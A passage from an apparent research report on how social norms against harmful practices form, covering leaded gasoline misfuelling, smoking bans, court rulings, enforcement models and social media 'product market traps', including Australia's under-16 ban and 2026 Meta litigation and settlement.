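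People's blood lead levels fell as the use of lead in gasoline declined. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in gasoline dropped by about 50% and average blood lead by 37%. Blood lead also rose and fell seasonally with gasoline sales. In Turin, researchers changed the isotope of lead in the local gasoline and then found the same change in residents' blood, which is hard to explain unless the lead came from the fuel. American blood lead fell by 78% between 1978 and 1991, though reductions of lead in paint and food cans may explain some of that drop.

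### What drivers thought of leaded fuel

Many drivers went to some trouble to buy leaded gasoline, which suggests that they did not disapprove of it. They put it into cars designed for unleaded, usually with a modified nozzle or a widened inlet, a practice called "misfuelling". EPA surveys found that drivers had misfuelled 13.5% of such cars in 1982 and 15.5% in 1983. *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported 14% in a survey of 14 cities. Almost 100 million vehicles needed unleaded fuel at the time, so 15.5% would be about 15 million.

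The true rate of misfuelling is uncertain. The EPA's surveys probably missed some offenders, because owners could refuse to have their cars tested. But *Vehicle misfueling in California*, which covers surveys from 1977 to 1982, puts the state's rate at only about 2%. Californian researchers watched people fill their tanks, whereas the EPA inspected cars, which could show signs of earlier misfuelling. California may also have had more law-abiding drivers or stricter checks.

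The main motive was price. Leaded regular cost about seven cents a gallon less than unleaded, or $1.40 less for a 20-gallon tank. *Driving Home Lessons about Fuel Switching* (Casey and Lewis, 1984) cites an industry estimate that every seven cents saved led to 26 cents in repairs, but drivers noticed the price at the pump first. Some also believed that their engines ran better on lead, and many did not know that it harmed children.

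People don't seem to have been ashamed of misfuelling either. EPA investigators found the police department of Copley, Ohio, filling its own vehicles from a leaded pump fitted with an unleaded nozzle. In Corpus Christi, Texas, a muffler shop did a lot of business removing catalytic converters, and 22 of the 24 altered vehicles came from the fleets of 14 businesses. Employees and mechanics must have known. By 1984, forty states had made it illegal for individuals to misfuel or tamper with converters, so these laws didn't have much of a social norm behind them.

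Most drivers who needed unleaded gasoline bought it, but the narrow fuel inlet, the law and the cost of repairs could explain that even if nobody disapproved of using leaded. In California, misfuelling was more than twice as common at self-service pumps as at pumps with an attendant. Drivers may have been embarrassed to ask an attendant for the wrong fuel, but attendants also had their own reason to refuse, because federal law punished the station rather than the driver. The surveys covered people's reasons for misfuelling, but apparently not their opinions of others who did it.

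Leaded exhaust harmed other people, as secondhand smoke did, but no norm formed against it, so harm to others is evidently not enough to produce one. A pedestrian couldn't tell which passing cars were burning lead and so had nobody to object to, whereas a diner could smell a cigarette and see who was holding it.

The EPA considered educating drivers about leaded gasoline, but Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) judged in the agency's economic analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, that this was unlikely to achieve much. A driver who used leaded fuel kept the whole saving and bore only a tiny fraction of the damage to health. Requiring annual inspections of every car in areas that didn't have them would have cost about $650 million, more than the new limit on lead in gasoline, and would have done nothing about older cars that could legally use leaded fuel.

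The agency instead tried to remove the reason for misfuelling. A limit of 0.1 grams of lead per gallon would make leaded regular cost more to produce than unleaded regular, so the price gap should narrow or disappear. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that the limit would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $1.9 billion, not counting any effect on adults' blood pressure. By 1995, leaded fuel made up 0.6% of gasoline sales (EPA, 1996).

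The lack of a norm did slow the decline in lead use. In 1982 the EPA had predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. By 1985 it expected 35.7 billion, an increase that EPA (1985) blamed on misfuelling. A product standard could end the use of leaded gasoline even if drivers didn't disapprove of it, but probably would have done so sooner if they had.

### Public concern as a mandate

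Public opinion may still have mattered in a different way, if regulators could act only because people worried about children. In 1970, before the EPA existed, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, petitioned the government to remove lead from exhaust. *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*, by NRDC, another group that fought leaded fuel, describes the danger to children becoming clearer to the public over time. Both groups have an interest in crediting public pressure, but officials also focused mainly on children when they announced the limits of 1973 and 1985.

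The best evidence comes from the fight over the Reagan administration's plans to deregulate. According to EDF (2011), the lead industry tried to reverse the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The government was sympathetic in 1982, yet the EPA made the rules stricter. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, writes that refiners turned against deregulation because the public was squarely opposed to it and because refiners who had already invested had a competitive interest in keeping the limits. Newell and Rogers put more weight on that interest and on new health evidence, though they also mention strong opposition from environmental groups and public health officials.

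Public concern probably protected the limits in 1982, and the Clean Air Act would hardly have passed without concern about dirty air. But a driver could want the government to get rid of leaded gasoline and still buy it to save $1.40 a tank, knowing that one car made almost no difference. If Loeb is right, the disapproval that mattered was of refiners and officials, and people didn't also have to disapprove of drivers.

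### How long it took

Leaded gasoline has no date at which a majority disapproved of using it, so the four dates used for tobacco and drunk driving need adapting. The best substitutes for that date, the last of the four, are 1986, when the lead content of gasoline had fallen by more than 98% from its 1970 level, and 1996, when leaded gasoline was banned. The nearest equivalent to the trigger is the Clean Air Act, although it was a law rather than a shock to public opinion.

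| Starting date | Year | Years to the 0.1-gram limit (1986) | Years to the ban (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use (90% of gasoline) | 1936 | 50 | 60 |
| Credible evidence of harm (Patterson) | 1965 | 21 | 31 |
| Nearest thing to a trigger (Clean Air Act) | 1970 | 16 | 26 |

Nearly all the lead was gone from gasoline within 21 years of credible evidence of harm, which this comparison dates to 1965. Counting the same way, the norm against smoking near non-smokers took 35 years and the norm against drunk driving took at least 47. The comparison depends heavily on starting in 1965, because Henderson had described the danger of leaded gasoline 40 years earlier, though he had no measurements of its effects on the public.

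Leaded gasoline was also easier to give up. Drivers had no attachment to the lead, so switching to unleaded fuel cost them a few cents and took away little they valued. With some AI products, a change developers make at the source may remove something users do value.

### Early and late countries

Some countries moved faster than the United States. All gasoline in Japan contained lead before 1975, but over 90% was unleaded by 1985, and Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* names Japan as the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, in 1986. Governments evidently didn't need public alarm about lead to act. The Soviet Union prohibited leaded gasoline in its largest cities in 1959 to save lead for the military, and Australia introduced unleaded fuel in 1985 mainly so that cars could use catalytic converters.

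Britain opposed stricter European limits in the late 1970s because it thought lead saved energy. In 1983 a royal commission concluded that ordinary blood lead levels were too close to harmful ones, and the government changed its position almost immediately. In March 1985 the European Common Market agreed to require unleaded fuel in every member country by 1989. The European Union banned leaded gasoline in 2000.

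The quickest change came last, in sub-Saharan Africa. Nearly every country there still used leaded fuel in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it, and all of them had banned it by 2006. Our World in Data takes this as proof that action can happen quickly, but those four years don't include the three decades in which Africans went on breathing lead after Americans could buy unleaded gasoline. By 2002 refiners also knew how to replace lead, and other countries had shown that cars would run without it.

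Countries that phased out leaded gasoline late often had practical reasons for waiting. Mexico and Israel delayed the phase-out in the 1980s because of the cost. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* lists officials' uncertainty about alternatives to lead and about the effects on refineries and existing cars. Manufacturers of the lead additive also looked for customers abroad as American sales declined, and the Ethyl Corporation reported that its overseas business grew tenfold between 1964 and 1981.

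Algeria used up the last stocks of leaded gasoline for road vehicles in July 2021. In Michigan Public's *The World Has Finally Stopped Using Leaded Gasoline*, Rob de Jong, who worked on the United Nations campaign against leaded gasoline from its start, recalls having to persuade people who had only ever used leaded fuel that unleaded was worth the extra money. But he blames the longest delays on war, in countries such as Iraq, Yemen and Afghanistan, and on chemical companies that bribed officials to buy large stockpiles.

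## Natural experiments and comparisons on what speeds a norm

For leaded gasoline, drunk driving and smoking near non-smokers, four to six decades passed between mass use and the last of the four dates. The longest delay came at a different stage in each case.

| | Smoking near non-smokers | Drunk driving | Leaded gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use | 1944 | 1933 | 1936 |
| Credible evidence of harm | 1950 | 1938 | 1965 |
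| Trigger | 1964 | 1980 | 1970 |
| Majority disapproval with changed behaviour | 1985 | 1985 (or 1992) | 1986 (lead nearly gone, no consumer norm) |
| *Years from mass use to evidence* | 6 | 5 | 29 |
| *Years from evidence to trigger* | 14 | 42 | 5 |
| *Years from trigger to last date* | 21 | 5 (or 12) | 16 |
| *Years from evidence to last date* | 35 | 47 (or 54) | 21 |
| *Years from mass use to last date* | 41 | 52 (or 59) | 50 |

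Drunk driving fits the common picture, in which people know about a harm for decades before a trigger brings sudden disapproval. With leaded gasoline, the longest wait was for credible evidence, and regulators acted soon after it appeared. With smoking, the longest wait came after the trigger if that was the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but before it if the trigger was Steinfeld's speech of 1971. *Smoking denormalization and tobacco endgames* (Hoek, Edwards and Waa, 2022) describes government policies and campaigns as progressively reducing smoking's acceptability, which suggests that no single event was responsible.

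An accelerator is a condition or action that shortens the time a norm takes to form. We can't identify one from the table because the three cases differ in too many ways. Norms against drunk driving strengthened quickly after 1980, but campaigns by bereaved mothers, new laws, heavy news coverage and a recession all coincided. Separating their effects requires experiments, or natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one condition for some people and not for others.

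### Correcting for success

People write histories of tobacco and drunk driving largely because opinion turned against both. A feature the two cases share, such as harm to bystanders, may be just as common among practices that nobody managed to stop.

One partial remedy is to study the early failures in each successful case, such as the short-lived state bans on cigarettes, the leaded gasoline scandal of 1924 and the children whom drunk drivers killed before MADD existed. Another remedy is to add cases with a different pace or outcome.

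Norms can shift quickly after an indoor smoking ban. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Fong, Hyland and colleagues (2006), in *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support*, surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it. The share who reported smoking in pubs fell from 98% to 5%, and smokers' support for a total ban there rose from 13% to 46%. In France, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that smokers' support for smoke-free bars rose from 29% before the law to 61% a year after it and 77% after five years. But Ireland acted 18 years after the American review of 1986 established that secondhand smoke causes disease, so counting from 2004 leaves out a long wait. Most of the Irish public also supported the ban before it became law. The Irish Examiner's *67% of public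 support pub ban on smoking* reported that figure while the ban was still a proposal.

American Prohibition failed although it began with unusually broad political support. Two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states approved the constitutional amendment banning the making, selling and transporting of alcohol, which took effect in January 1920. Drinking remained legal, and many people kept drinking at home and in illegal bars. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933, the only time it has repealed one. Legislators' votes were evidently a poor measure of what drinkers expected of one another, and neither sellers nor customers had much reason to call the police.

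The norm against phone use while driving has formed slowly and is still incomplete. By 1997 researchers had linked phone calls at the wheel to about four times the usual risk of a crash. At least 29 years after the first credible evidence, most American states ban texting while driving and most drivers condemn it, but many of them still do it. Like drunk driving, phone use has killed bystanders, left families grieving and led to laws. But police can't test for a text message as they can for alcohol, and a driver alone in a car has no one beside him to object, so people who disapprove rarely have a chance to say so when it would matter.

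### A court ruling and what people think others think

Legislatures often act when opinion is already moving, so a change in norms seen after a law may have started earlier and helped to cause the law. Public debate about a proposed law can also shift norms by itself. US Supreme Court rulings are somewhat better for research because their dates are known in advance and voters don't decide them.

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck, reports two studies of the June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. The first was an experiment before the ruling, with more than 1,600 people according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that the court would probably rule in favour, and others that it probably wouldn't. Those who read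 that a favourable ruling was likely thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

For the other study, the researchers surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. Immediately after the real Supreme Court ruling, both liberals and conservatives sharply raised their estimates of other Americans' support for same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. Tankard, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, explains that other commitments, such as religion, keep personal opinions from shifting. The ruling applied everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected comparison group. Still, the change came within weeks, too quickly for a slow trend in opinion to explain.

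People may have taken the court as a guide to public opinion, or they may have noticed the celebrations. A later ruling helps separate these explanations. In May 2022 a leaked draft revealed that the court would probably end the constitutional right to abortion. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, by members of Paluck's laboratory, describes a survey that followed about 3,000 people. Their own views on abortion again stayed the same, but they now thought that more Americans supported legal abortion, a shift half as large as the one in 2015. If they had taken the court as their guide, they would have thought that fewer did. Protests and angry posts had followed the leak, and the researchers conclude that people may learn more from the public reaction to a decision than from the decision itself.

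This fits the trial in Riyadh, where men changed their behaviour after learning what other men thought. A ruling or law may speed up a norm mainly by letting people show one another what they think. If so, a decision that hardly anyone notices would do little, and one that provokes loud opposition could have the opposite of its intended effect. However, both rulings concerned what people should be free to do, and disapproval of a harm might spread differently.

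### Just above and just below the legal limit

In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) found a way to study the effect of laws without waiting for one to change. Driving with 0.079% alcohol in the blood is practically as dangerous as driving with 0.081%. If people judge the second much more harshly where the legal limit is 0.08%, the difference must come from the law.

The economists described such cases to about 5,800 people in Britain and China and asked how socially appropriate each act was. The cases covered sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors, carrying undeclared cash into a country, drink driving and speeding. In one version, participants earned money when their answers matched those of others, so they had a reason to report what people generally think rather than just their own opinion.

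For the first three, appropriateness dropped abruptly at the legal threshold but not at thresholds with no legal meaning. For drink driving and speeding, the effect was weak or absent. Lane and colleagues suggest that people considered these two offences less intentional or harder for the police to detect. A driver may not know that he is slightly over the limit, so others can infer little about his character from his crossing it.

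This is strong evidence that a law can shape a norm, and also that some laws don't. But the method only detects a jump at the limit, so it would miss the effect if lowering the limit from 0.10% to 0.08% made people disapprove more of all driving after drinking. The fall in fatal crashes among very drunk American drivers seemed to suggest that kind of general effect. The experiments also don't measure how long a new law takes to change a norm.

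### Scotland with a ban and England without one

Scotland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other enclosed public places in March 2006, and the rest of the United Kingdom followed 12 to 15 months later. In *A longitudinal study of policy effect (smoke-free legislation) on smoking norms*, Brown, Moodie and Hastings used that gap to compare smokers who lived under a ban with smokers who didn't. They interviewed 507 smokers in Scotland and 507 in the rest of the UK one month before the Scottish ban, and tried to reach them again a year later.

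| Average score among smokers | Scotland, 2006 | Scotland, 2007 | Rest of UK, 2006 | Rest of UK, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a ban in pubs (1 to 4) | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| Perceived unacceptability of smoking (1 to 5) | 2.21 | 3.27 | 2.28 | 3.21 |

Support for a ban rose by 0.31 points in Scotland and by 0.20 points elsewhere, so the increase without a ban was about two thirds the size of Scotland's. Data from Scotland alone would have made the whole increase look like an effect of the ban. The sense that smoking was unacceptable rose by about a full point in both places, and the small difference between them in 2007 could easily be chance.

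The ban may still have had an effect that this comparison misses. Smokers in England knew that their own ban was coming and could follow the news from Scotland, so they weren't a comparison group unaffected by bans. Nearly half the smokers also dropped out before the second interview. The size of the increase is odd, because the four-country survey of daily smokers found almost no change in perceived disapproval between 2005–2006 and 2006–2007. One of the three questions behind the score asked whether there were fewer places where the respondent felt comfortable smoking, which partly measures restrictions rather than what other people think.

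*The impact of smokefree legislation in Scotland* (Hyland, Hassan and colleagues, 2009) used the same surveys and also found that support for smoke-free policies increased more in Scotland than in the rest of the UK. Smoking in Scottish pubs and workplaces fell dramatically by comparison, but signs of quitting and the change in the share of smokers with smoke-free homes did not differ. People apparently learned where they should not smoke without concluding that they should not smoke at all. The same split appeared in Ireland, where 85% of people supported bans in pubs and 29% still smoked, according to a later European survey reported by Cullen in *90% of public supports ban on smoking*.

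The Scottish smoking ban led some people to quit sooner. *Impact of Scottish Smoke-Free Legislation on Smoking Quit Attempts and Prevalence* tracked prescriptions for nicotine replacement, which rose sharply about three months before the ban began. Smoking fell by 1.7 percentage points, but within a year prescriptions had returned to their earlier level, and smoking also returned to its previous trend. The researchers think the approaching ban hurried smokers who already planned to quit, leaving fewer to do so in the following months. An intervention can therefore appear to speed up change for a year without making a lasting difference.

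### Hiding cigarettes from view

Scotland required shops to keep cigarettes out of sight, starting with supermarkets in April 2013 and adding small shops in April 2015. *Adolescents' perceptions of tobacco accessibility and smoking norms and attitudes* tracked the effect with yearly surveys in four secondary schools, with 6,202 responses from 4,836 pupils between 2013 and 2017.

The unadjusted share of pupils who thought their friends considered smoking OK rose from 14.7% in 2013, before either ban, to 18.2% in 2017. But occasional or regular e-cigarette use among pupils also rose, from about 3% in 2014–2015 to 12% in 2016–2017, and these users had roughly three times the odds of thinking that their friends accepted smoking. Once the researchers adjusted for e-cigarette use and other differences, the odds that a pupil personally approved of smoking were 33% lower after the bans, while the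 odds of believing that friends approved did not change (odds ratio 1.00, margin of error 0.78 to 1.29).

Even the fall in personal approval is uncertain. The 2013 survey didn't ask about e-cigarettes, so the adjustment in effect compares later pupils who had never used them with all the pupils of 2013. Pupils who avoid e-cigarettes may be more cautious. The study also had no comparison group outside Scotland. If the ban changed attitudes, pupils who often visited shops should have changed most, but they didn't.

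Attitudes may have changed here while the perceived norm did not, which is the reverse of what Tankard and Paluck found. A possible reason is that removing a product from view may make it less appealing without showing teenagers whether their friends disapprove of it, whereas a celebration in the street lets people see what others think.

### Laws that run ahead of opinion

A law can fail to change a norm, or even make matters worse. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models how this happens. In the model, the authorities observe only a small share of behaviour, so they depend on people to report one another. Each person chooses how to behave and then meets a random partner. People who obey the law report partners who break it, but those who break it themselves keep quiet for fear of being caught.

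If inspectors catch a share *η* of offenders by themselves, and a share *s* of the population breaks the law, an offender's chance of being caught is

*η* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *s*).

Suppose inspectors catch 5% of offenders. When 20% of people break the law, an offender has an 81% chance of being caught, because most partners are willing to report. When 80% break it, the chance falls to 24%, even though the law, the fine and the number of inspectors are the same. The lower risk of being caught tempts more people to break the law, which lowers the risk further.

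A very strict law can start this spiral by immediately turning most of the population into offenders. Tightening the law gradually avoids this. A town where most adults smoke in public could start by banning smoking in hospitals, where few people smoke and nearly everyone can obey. The next generation grows up seeing less smoking and is less inclined to smoke in public, so a later ban in restaurants makes fewer people offenders. Higher fines reduce the number of people who break the law, but the remaining offenders are the most determined and break it more severely than before. An excessive law also weakens other laws, because people who break one are reluctant to call the police about anything else.

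The model defines a norm as the behaviour people expect from others, which is closer to a descriptive norm than to disapproval. It is a theory, and its support comes from historical examples. The accompanying VoxEU article describes duelling in France, which Louis XIII outlawed in 1626. He and his successor, Louis XIV, had officers executed for it, yet officers fought an estimated 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. Both duellists were breaking the law, and the witnesses usually shared their code of honour, so almost nobody who saw a duel wanted to report it.

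The same reasoning explains why the Irish pub ban worked even though only 13% of smokers supported it. Smokers in pubs sat among staff and non-smokers, most of whom supported the law. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* found that Scottish bar staff expected good effects from their ban and became more positive once it was in force, though 55% of the managers the researchers approached refused to take part. *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars* reports that bans had worked in most countries, but that in Poland and Slovakia nicotine in the air did not fall to very low levels.

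Opinion can also harden in a backlash. Thirty-five American states had legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. Anti-gay bias fell more sharply in those states, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the other 15, Inverse reports, bias had been falling but rose after the ruling. States where bias was already fading fastest may have been the first to legalise, which would explain part of the contrast but not the rise in the other 15. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that the backlash had since faded.

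*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a research review, reports that most of the studies it covers found greater public support for the rights of sexual minorities rather than a backlash. It lists four possible responses to a new law: opinion may turn against it, move towards it, split into camps or stay where it was.

### Accelerators ranked by evidence

The ranking below reflects how well researchers have established that each accelerator works, not how large its effect is.

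| Rank | Accelerator | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showing people that others already share their view | Randomised trial in Riyadh, laboratory polls, surveys around two court rulings | Mostly tested on what people may do, not on what others condemn |
| 2 | Restricting a visible act that most people already oppose | Scottish ban compared with the rest of the UK, surveys in Ireland and France | Changed behaviour and support, with no clear effect on perceived disapproval |
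| 3 | Tightening rules in steps, starting where support is strongest | Same-sex marriage in American states, Acemoglu and Jackson's model, local smoking laws | Places that acted early may have been changing anyway |
| 4 | Offering an easy substitute for the harmful act | Designated drivers, models of low-sacrifice norms | No control group |
| 5 | Drawing attention to victims other than the user | Histories of secondhand smoke and drunk driving | Equally present in cases that failed or stalled |

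Attention to victims ranks last because it has many counterexamples, though campaigners often put it first. These include leaded exhaust, which harmed children; duels, which killed thousands; and distracted driving, which still kills pedestrians. Attention to victims may be necessary but not sufficient, since both norms dated here formed only after campaigners had drawn attention to the people harmed by someone else's smoking or drinking.

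The table omits published evidence of harm because it was slow to produce a norm on its own. It had more effect when it reached a regulator with the power to change the product, as happened with lead.

The two best-supported ways to speed up a norm both require an existing majority, like those in Riyadh and Ireland. None of these studies found a quick way to create one.

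## Social media and phones, a case still under way

The quickest changes in norms depended on a private majority, and social media may already have one. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of the Instagram users in an experiment would prefer a world without Instagram, even though they use it. Social media is the closest precedent for engagement-optimized AI because the platforms earn money by selling their users' attention to advertisers, most people use them by choice, and researchers disagree about how much harm they do. Nobody knows yet how the case will end.

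### The four dates so far

By about 2012 most American teenagers used social media, and smartphones were becoming common among them. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. After these reports, several states investigated the company, according to MTSU, a university in Tennessee. The investigation led dozens of states to sue Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. That May, the US Surgeon General issued an advisory on social media's possible "harm to the mental health and well-being of children and adolescents" and called for more research.

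| Date | Year | Years so far (to 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass use by teenagers | About 2012 | 14 |
| Credible evidence of harm (disputed) | 2022 | 4 |
| Trigger (Facebook disclosures) | 2021 | 5 |
| Majority disapproval with changed behaviour | Not reached | |

The date of credible evidence is the hardest to fix. One candidate is 2022, when the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin published a study comparing American colleges that Facebook reached at different times in its first years. They found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The Facebook documents don't qualify, because the company's researchers were not independent and had not published their findings. If 2022 is right, the trigger came before the evidence, which didn't happen with tobacco, drunk driving or leaded gasoline.

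The choice of 2021 as the trigger is also provisional. If disapproval rises much faster after the court cases of 2026, historians may well treat those cases as the trigger and 2021 as an early warning.

Social media has not reached the last date, which requires a clear decline in use, because the typical user worldwide still spends more than two hours a day on it. But fourteen years is not long by historical standards. Americans were still smoking more every year fourteen years after the corresponding date for cigarettes.

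### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, one of the economists behind the trial in Riyadh, wanted to know whether people who use a platform are glad it exists. In 2023 he and his colleagues recruited more than 1,000 American college students for experiments on TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, map apps. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps.

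First, each student with an account named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate it for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and only students who had asked for that amount or less could receive it. Students did best to answer honestly, because asking for too much could mean missing a good offer. Second, they named a price again, this time told that the other participants at their university would also get offers to quit. Third, they put a value on deactivating all participants' accounts, including their own, and could either demand money for it or offer to pay.

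| Average value of four weeks of the platform to its users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Quitting when others have offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | −$24 | −$6 |
| *Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit* | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Suppose *X* is the share of other people who use a platform, *u*(1, *X*) is what a person gets from using it, and *u*(0, *X*) is what the person gets from staying off it. A world without the platform counts as zero. Someone is in a trap when

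*u*(1, *X*) > *u*(0, *X*) and *u*(1, *X*) < 0.

Users are then better off on the platform than off it, but worse off than if it didn't exist. For the average TikTok user, *u*(1, *X*) is −$24 and using it is worth $55 more than staying off, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. Most of TikTok's apparent value to its users is therefore relief from being left out. When the economists asked users who wished the platform away why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, so the students were not simply tired of their phones.

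The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for four weeks without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% would have paid and 57% would prefer a world without it. More than half of the Instagram users declined to give the account name they needed to take part, and they may have valued the platform differently from those who did. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students joined, and participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at about 45%. Their doubt probably didn't create the result, because those who thought the deactivation more likely were keener to have the platform gone.

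### Why a trap hides disapproval

A student who sees her classmates scrolling through TikTok at lunch will assume that they like it, and they will assume the same about her. The company can draw the same conclusion from the time she spends on the app. This resembles the pluralistic ignorance in Riyadh, but it is harder to fix. A Saudi husband who learned what his neighbours thought could sign his wife up for a job service that afternoon, but a student who learns that most of her friends would like to be rid of Instagram will still miss their plans if she leaves alone. The information helps only if it makes her expect others to leave too, as the polls evidently did in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues.

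It is also hard to know whom to blame. People who don't use a platform suffer from its popularity, and 83% of the students without TikTok would have paid something for everyone else to quit. But each user adds very little to the pressure on them, so nobody can reasonably object to one classmate for having an account the way a diner can object to a man smoking at the next table.

Parents face the same trap when a child asks for a phone because everyone in the class has one. Some American parents try to escape it by signing the Wait Until 8th pledge, a promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, so a parent can sign without risking that her child will be the only one without a phone. In the threshold model, this brings *c*, the penalty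 for acting alone, close to zero. The signatures also show parents how many others feel as they do. Ten families may be enough because a child mostly cares about a few friends.

Bursztyn and colleagues propose similar agreements among college students, such as hours when nobody uses social media. Some of these researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises such breaks, so they have a stake in the idea. Still, the group calls it an open question whether many people will adopt it.

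### Phones in schools

A school can do for a whole class what a pledge does for ten families. If every phone is in a locker, no pupil misses out on the group chat at lunch, because nobody is using it. Phone use in class is also visible, and a teacher is there to object, so it is more like smoking in a pub than scrolling alone in bed.

American schools restricted phones quickly. By July 2025, six states had statewide restrictions, and another 27 and the District of Columbia required school districts to adopt their own. By early 2026, 34 states and the District restricted or prohibited phones in schools. Worldwide, about 40% of education systems had school phone bans by the end of 2024.

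These rules show that legislators in very different states expected little resistance. They don't prove that pupils disapprove of phones in class, just as Prohibition didn't prove that Americans disapproved of drinking. The rules also cover only the school day, so pupils can return to the same apps on the bus home.

### Australia's under-16 law

Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring the major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, a maximum the government plans to double.

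Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has had modest first results. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the online safety regulator found that the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots, so any shift from social media to chatbots was too small to detect.

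A separate study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms after three months. About two thirds of participants had met an age check, often one that only asked their age. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Daily use didn't change among those aged 12 and 13. It fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover, so the law may have had a small effect on the older children it targets.

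iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has defended the law by likening it to minimum drinking ages. Drinking ages saved lives in the United States even though many teenagers broke them. But a teenager who drinks less is safer whatever his friends do, whereas a girl who loses her Instagram account while four fifths of her friends keep theirs gets the worst outcome in the trap. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, a ban that removes a fifth of accounts could do much less than a fifth of the good of removing them all, and might even leave some children worse off.

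Three months is too little time to judge the law. Its largest effect could be on children who were nine or ten when it began and who may never open an account if their friends don't. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws without waiting for the results.

### The verdicts of spring 2026

Two American juries found against social media companies in the spring of 2026. In one case, New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and hiding what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps. The jury found thousands of violations, which carried a $375 million penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to put warnings on its platforms and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours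 a day.

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health with addictive design. The award was only $6 million, but thousands of similar suits were pending. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

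### Meta's settlement

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland over features that they said drew children into compulsive use. In the trial's second week, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, though *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) counts 51. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion. Florida's attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts", and the state is still suing.

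Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, most of which must last ten years. Teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which they can lift only with a parent's permission. By default, Meta will block the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits.

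Like the limits on lead in gasoline, these changes alter the product and don't depend on users' disapproval. They came five years after the Facebook disclosures, whereas tobacco's Master Settlement came 48 years after the first solid evidence. They could also unintentionally affect norms if parents come to see two hours a day as the proper amount.

### What depends on TikTok and YouTube

Teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) describes a study that applied the settlement's rules to earlier records of teenagers' app use. Meta's apps made up only 19.7% of these teenagers' time on five large platforms.

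| Effect of the rules on teenagers in the study | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
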